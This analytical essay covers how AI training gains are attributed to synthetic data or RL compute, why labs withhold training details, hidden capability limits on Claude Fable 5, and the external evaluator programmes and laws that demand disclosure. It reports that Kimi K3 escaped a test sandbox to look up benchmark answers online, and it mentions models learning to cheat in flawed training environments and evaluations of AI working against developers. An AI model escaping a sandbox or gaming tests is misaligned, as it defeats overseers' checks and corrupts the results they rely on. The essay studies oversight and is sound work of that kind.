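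The comparison doesn't show how much of the other 48 points came from compute. Moonshot kept the ordinary coding data, from which the model may have learned most of the same skills, and also changed its RL software and its checks on environments. Maier notes that Moonshot didn't disclose how much compute it used or what the training data contained. It is also unclear whether the two versions received equal amounts of training, since a developer may replace the removed data with something else.

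Moonshot also writes that each increase in RL compute brings "stable, predictable returns", but gives no curve or formula. Its results suggest that no single rate of return would describe the model. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, against 55.95% for Kimi K3, a gain of about 5 points. The same additional training came with a gain of about 48 points on another kind of programming, even after Moonshot removed the data most relevant to it.

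Moonshot's comparisons with rivals are harder to interpret. According to Maier, the rivals' scores came from public leaderboards, other companies' documents and Moonshot's own tests. On a test of financial analysis, Moonshot gave rival models zero for any attempt that looked up the reference answers online. That rule is sensible, and Constantin reports that Moonshot's own Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox in August to find a benchmark's answers on the internet. But scores produced under such different conditions can't show how much a given amount of training improves a model.

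At the launch, Moonshot promised to publish the weights of the 81% version by 4 November. Those weights would let other researchers test that version, but not the 90.5% one.

### If the gains keep coming

A developer could reply that none of these doubts matters if each new model beats the last on tests that independent researchers wrote after the models were trained. The models can't have trained on questions that didn't exist, and contamination and selective reporting can't be the main reason for such improvement.

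This is a strong reply to the suspicion that progress is mostly an illusion. Anyone with access to a model can also run the tests, whether or not the developer discloses anything. New tests in an old format are less convincing, because synthetic practice tasks may resemble them too, but using a variety of tests from different authors would largely solve this problem.

Independent tests don't always support a developer's claims. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Kimi K3 scored close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in an independent British test of cyber abilities. The Decoder says it was also far behind in mathematics. Kimi K3 may still have been a large improvement on Moonshot's earlier models, but these results weaken the claim that it had nearly caught up with the leading Western ones, at least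 in those two fields.

Repeated gains on independent tests show that models are getting better, but not why. For example, Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Outsiders can't tell from this comparison whether the improvement came from more RL, better training tasks, distillation or a better base model.

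For many purposes, the cause of past gains doesn't matter. A company choosing a model needs to know only how well it works. People can even forecast gains without knowing the cause, as long as everything that produced past gains continues. In the invented example, if a developer finds another 12-point improvement in its data each time it increases compute tenfold, it will keep gaining 20 points per model under either explanation.

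The explanations lead to different forecasts when one ingredient runs short. Suppose the developer can't afford more compute but keeps improving its data. The next model gains nothing if compute explained all of the earlier improvement, and 12 points if data explained 12 points of it. If good new training tasks run out while compute keeps growing, the next model gains 20 points under the first explanation and 8 under the second. Repeated success on independent tests can't show in advance which forecast is right, because compute and data were improving together the whole time.

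## Why the methods are withheld and what outsiders can still check

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably already have most of the figures needed to separate the effect of better data from that of more compute. They have several reasons to keep those figures private, but these reasons don't justify hiding everything.

### What secrecy protects

The most obvious reason to withhold training methods is commercial. A method can take enormous computing power to discover, and others can sometimes copy it from one sentence. Khatri and colleagues' finding about more precise arithmetic in a model's last layer came from a very large project, but a rival could adopt the change within days of reading about it. The commercial argument for withholding overall figures is much weaker. If a company learned that models had written 40% of OpenAI's pretraining text, it still wouldn't know how to produce text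 of the same quality.

Copyright gives developers another reason for secrecy, because a full list of sources could help an author sue. If a model rewrote a textbook to make synthetic data, the publisher would learn from an honest account of that data that its book was used, even if none of the original sentences survived. This explains why developers withhold their sources, but not why they withhold how much compute went into RL. It is also a poor reason from the public's point of view, since it keeps evidence from people who may have a valid claim.

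Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has argued that such details could also show other laboratories how to speed up, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Commercial interest and fear of a race both favour hiding the same facts, so we can't tell from the secrecy which mattered more. Against hostile states, secrecy protects only what their developers haven't already found, which may be less than it seems, because Chinese companies publish more about RL than American ones do.

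Security is a good reason for withholding a few specific things. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because attackers could use it, and a list of known flaws in a verifier would help people exploit them. But Moonshot published the effect of removing security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro without publishing the data.

### The limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic went beyond keeping its methods private and tried to stop its own product from helping competitors. According to the Claude Fable 5 system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic limited the model's usefulness for building frontier language models because recent models can speed up their own development. The limits apply to work such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

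Users could see Fable 5's other limits, on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, but the new ones were hidden. The model would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, or retraining a small number of its parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

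One argument for hiding such a limit is that if the model announces each block, someone trying to get round it can reword the request until the announcements stop. But hiding it also means that honest users can't trust any answer on the subject. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic's low estimate of the average share of traffic affected did little to reassure people in the field. If 1% of requests were about building AI, 0.03% of all traffic would be 3% of those requests. Outsiders couldn't check the estimate, because affected users wouldn't know they were affected. A researcher testing Fable 5 on AI engineering might have measured the weakened version and published the result as the model's real ability.

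Anthropic partly reversed the policy within about two days. It kept the restriction but stopped concealing it, so Fable 5 would tell users when it refused these requests or passed them to a weaker model. *Behold Mythos!* objects to this version too, and compares it to Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software on Windows. Unlike Windows, though, a model might give rivals some of its developer's engineering skill. According to Anthropic's EU summary for Claude Opus 5, the company may train on records of its employees' work with internal models, so a model could conceivably repeat methods that Anthropic keeps secret.

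The system card gave both a commercial and a safety motive. Using Claude to develop competing models already broke the terms of service, and Anthropic wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". The limits applied to careful and careless developers alike, which fits a commercial motive at least as well as a safety one.

### What disclosure would be good for

Forecasters have the clearest need for the withheld details, because better data and more compute can explain the same past scores and still imply different future ones. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds existing evidence insufficient for measuring how far AI is automating AI research, and says that better access to indicators would be valuable. It also warns that new data may not settle the argument, because experts start from different assumptions about how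 research works. The same could happen with training methods. If OpenAI revealed that RL took 40% of its training compute, one reader might conclude that RL keeps producing gains, and another that it now needs much more compute to produce them.

Regulators need some of the same facts because they use compute to decide which rules apply. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A student model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would fall below that threshold if only its own training counted, even if its teacher's training took a hundred times as many. The Act's preamble says that the total should include the generation of synthetic data, but a regulator can apply that only if it knows how the developer made the data.

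The safety argument for disclosure is that problems can begin before outsiders see a model. Flawed training environments can teach a model to cheat and then to misbehave elsewhere, and an outsider who has only the finished model must find such habits by trial and error. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. These are strong reasons to inform evaluators, but weaker reasons to inform the public.

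Developers have the least reason to share the results that would most benefit science. Open studies disagree about whether larger models need more synthetic text or less, for example. One well-designed comparison at full size could settle much of that disagreement, but publishing it would save every rival the cost of running the experiment.

### What outsiders can measure for themselves

Epoch AI estimates training compute in two main ways. If a developer publishes the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), the formula 6 × N × D gives a rough total. Leading closed developers publish neither, so outsiders have to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of their capacity in use and the length of the run.

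OpenAI said it used more than 100,000 chips for GPT-6 Astra. The other values below are assumptions chosen to show how quickly the uncertainty grows.

| | Low assumption | High assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of run | 30 days | 90 days |
| Operations per second, per chip | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Share of capacity used | 30% | 40% |
| Total operations | 8 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁶ |

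A tenfold range is narrow enough to track growth in compute over several years, but too wide to show whether one model used three times as much as its predecessor. It also can't separate pretraining compute from RL compute. For RL at closed companies, outsiders have only analysts' guesses and charts without units.

Outsiders can use new benchmarks to measure the result of training without knowing the method. A benchmark can also hint at the method if it tests one skill in two formats, one that suppliers of training environments commonly sell and one that nobody has used before. A much higher score in the familiar format would suggest that practice on that format explains part of the score. These tests need many questions, because a score of 60% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Each question also stops being new once developers have seen it.

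Shared habits of style can suggest that one model was trained on another's output. A model trained on the K2 Team's uncleaned programming exercises, for example, would probably have picked up the habit of wishing the reader good luck. If a new model shares several odd habits with Claude, its developer may have trained it on Claude's output, but the habits could also have come from Claude's writing that users posted on the web. Outsiders can't tell from these habits how much of the text was used in training, and a careful developer can remove the obvious ones. The method is weakest when the original model is unreleased, because outsiders have no sample of its writing to compare.

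Statistical tests on the model itself have a similar limit. Shen and colleagues describe comparing the probability a model assigns to text it was supposedly trained on with the probability it assigns to text left out of training. This can help confirm that a developer used the data it disclosed, but it can't show that the developer disclosed everything, because an outsider wouldn't know what else to test. A model can also memorise a passage without ever reproducing it for a user.

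Replication explains more about a method than any other outside check. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 with almost no technical detail, and four months later DeepSeek published R1, with its formulas. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Without such confirmation, a replication shows only that a method can produce the result, because the closed developer may have reached it another way.

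### How much the gap between open and closed models reveals

The more secret methods are worth, the further behind open-weight developers should be. R1 came out four months after o1, which suggests that one important secret quickly lost much of its value. For more recent models, the size of the gap depends on the test. Kimi K3, for example, came much closer to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks than in an independent test of cyber abilities.

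Neither result measures the value of secret methods, because the models differ in other ways. Suppose a closed model leads an open one by 12 points and used three times as much compute, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points. Compute then explains about 7 points of the lead and leaves 5 for better methods. Now suppose the open model gained 4 points by learning from the closed model's answers. Without that, it would have trailed by 16 points, and the closed developer's methods would account for 9 points instead of 5. Outsiders don't know any of these numbers for Kimi K3 and its rivals.

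The gap between closed and open-weight models is hard to interpret for several other reasons. Closed companies can use everything that open developers publish as well as their own findings. They also keep their newest models for internal use, so a comparison of released models can understate their lead. The open-weight developers DeepSeek and Moonshot release parameters and describe their techniques but keep most of their data and environments secret, so a small gap might mean that they have good secrets of their own.

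### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has seen more of a closed developer's training than any other outside group, as far as is publicly known. It gained access to Anthropic's internal figures in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

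METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The scope included training. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which included metrics on pretraining and RL, training compute in each domain, and staff interviews. Synthetic data is not on the list.

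Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Outsiders could not have established this from benchmark scores. The finding helps narrow down the causes of recent gains, but it doesn't separate the effects of synthetic data, better RL and a better design. METR subjectively estimated that AI's help with research accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

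Readers can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was free to say that there were redactions and whether they mattered, and it said readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

For an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could study the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR reported no redactions important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text. The contrast with the later exercise suggests that developers can be fairly open about a model's behaviour but are much more guarded about evidence of how training produces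 progress.

Private access was still useful. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa writes that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below double and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public statement was accurate but sounded more certain than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

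OpenAI announced a narrower programme in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject | Access to training | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | Samples of checkpoints and attempts, monitoring records | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
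| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, and whether training encourages it | Relevant training data, checkpoints, records of changes to training | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Many transcripts from earlier training and testing | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The models' internal workings | Findings as the work proceeds, with OpenAI's researchers as the main audience |

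These teams' stated aims all concern behaviour and safeguards, so none of them has the job of measuring synthetic data or RL compute. They may still see relevant evidence. METR could work out the average length of an attempt from its samples, but it would need the total number of attempts to estimate the compute. Apollo Research will see training data, but only the data relevant to its question.

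Outside evaluators at OpenAI work under different publication terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's and that it may publish nothing about internal-only models. But it will report which access requests OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with a right to explain the limits of its work. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short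 of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

Some critics doubt that such arrangements can work at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and only powers that Anthropic could withdraw. METR itself has disclosed the ties. Its disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is some evidence of independent judgement, but the objection about powers remains, because an evaluator who depends on a company's consent can lose access after an unwelcome report.

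### What governments can demand

Unlike invited evaluators, the European AI Office can legally require developers to disclose information. Besides a public summary of training content, the AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the Office on request. This documentation must cover the training methods and main design choices, the origin and curation of the data, the number of data points, and the compute and time used in training. Many open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement. The Office can also demand further information and evaluate a model itself, if necessary through its source code. It could presumably obtain the share of synthetic data or a breakdown of RL compute, although the law doesn't specifically mention either. Confidentiality rules would keep most of the answers from the public, and the Office has few people to study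 them.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and a report with each new model, notify the state of serious incidents, and send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. The law does not require developers to disclose the composition of their training data or how much RL they used. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the originals for five years, which at least makes it harder to remove something unnoticed.

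### Partial disclosure

Confidential reporting would give the facts to people who don't build AI models. The British Parliament's business committee is testing the idea. It asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment, and the company refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called the missing material highly commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that the case against publication doesn't justify withholding the material from a committee that has to scrutinise the risks.

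Byrne's argument is good because a committee can't train a rival model. The remaining objection is that documents leak and a leak can't be undone, though a reading room that allows no copies would reduce that risk. The public would also have to trust someone else's summary of a confidential report, but an elected committee or a regulator would at least not depend on the company's goodwill for access.

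Developers could also publish the share of synthetic data in broad bands, such as under 10%, 10 to 25%, 25 to 50%, and over 50%. A competitor would learn very little from this. But it is hard to decide what to count as synthetic. *K2-Horizon* could fall in the third or fourth band, depending on whether the synthetic pages inside its web category are counted, and a developer could choose whichever definition looked better. Separate bands for rephrased pages, worked solutions and text written from scratch would help, because these kinds of data have such different effects.

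A band for RL's share of total compute has the same problem, and it is worse. If the 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek's R1-Zero made in training averaged 8,000 tokens, the model wrote about 42 billion tokens. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so RL used eight operations per parameter on each of those tokens, while pretraining used six on each of 14.8 trillion. By that count, RL took about 0.4% as much compute as pretraining. But DeepSeek reported about 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero's RL and 2.66 million for pretraining the base model, which puts RL at 3.8%. Both answers are honest, but they differ by a factor of ten because chips work much less efficiently when a model writes one token at a time.

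A disclosure rule would have to specify the unit of measurement and whether to count failed experiments and the work of teacher models. Developers could also object that disclosing the fraction spent on RL would reveal their strategy. If a rival saw it rise from 5% to 50%, the rival would learn that the leading company still found RL worth the money. Reporting only broad ranges would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

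Developers have begun to publish some measurements voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute and that outside evaluators monitor the figures. It includes a snapshot from Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has released data on its models' perplexity over time, a measure of how well they predict text. Perplexity can show whether prediction keeps improving, but outsiders would also need to know the compute and data used for each model to explain the improvement. Companies that choose their own measures can stop publishing them when a trend becomes embarrassing, so a fixed reporting format would be more useful than a single release.

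Companies could answer much of the commercial objection by publishing a model's data shares and compute a year or two after its release, because methods lose value as rivals rediscover them. Old figures are of limited use for predicting the next model, but they would let researchers test past claims about scaling. Anthropic could say in one sentence whether Claude 3.5 Opus helped to train the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two years later a competitor would probably gain little from the answer.
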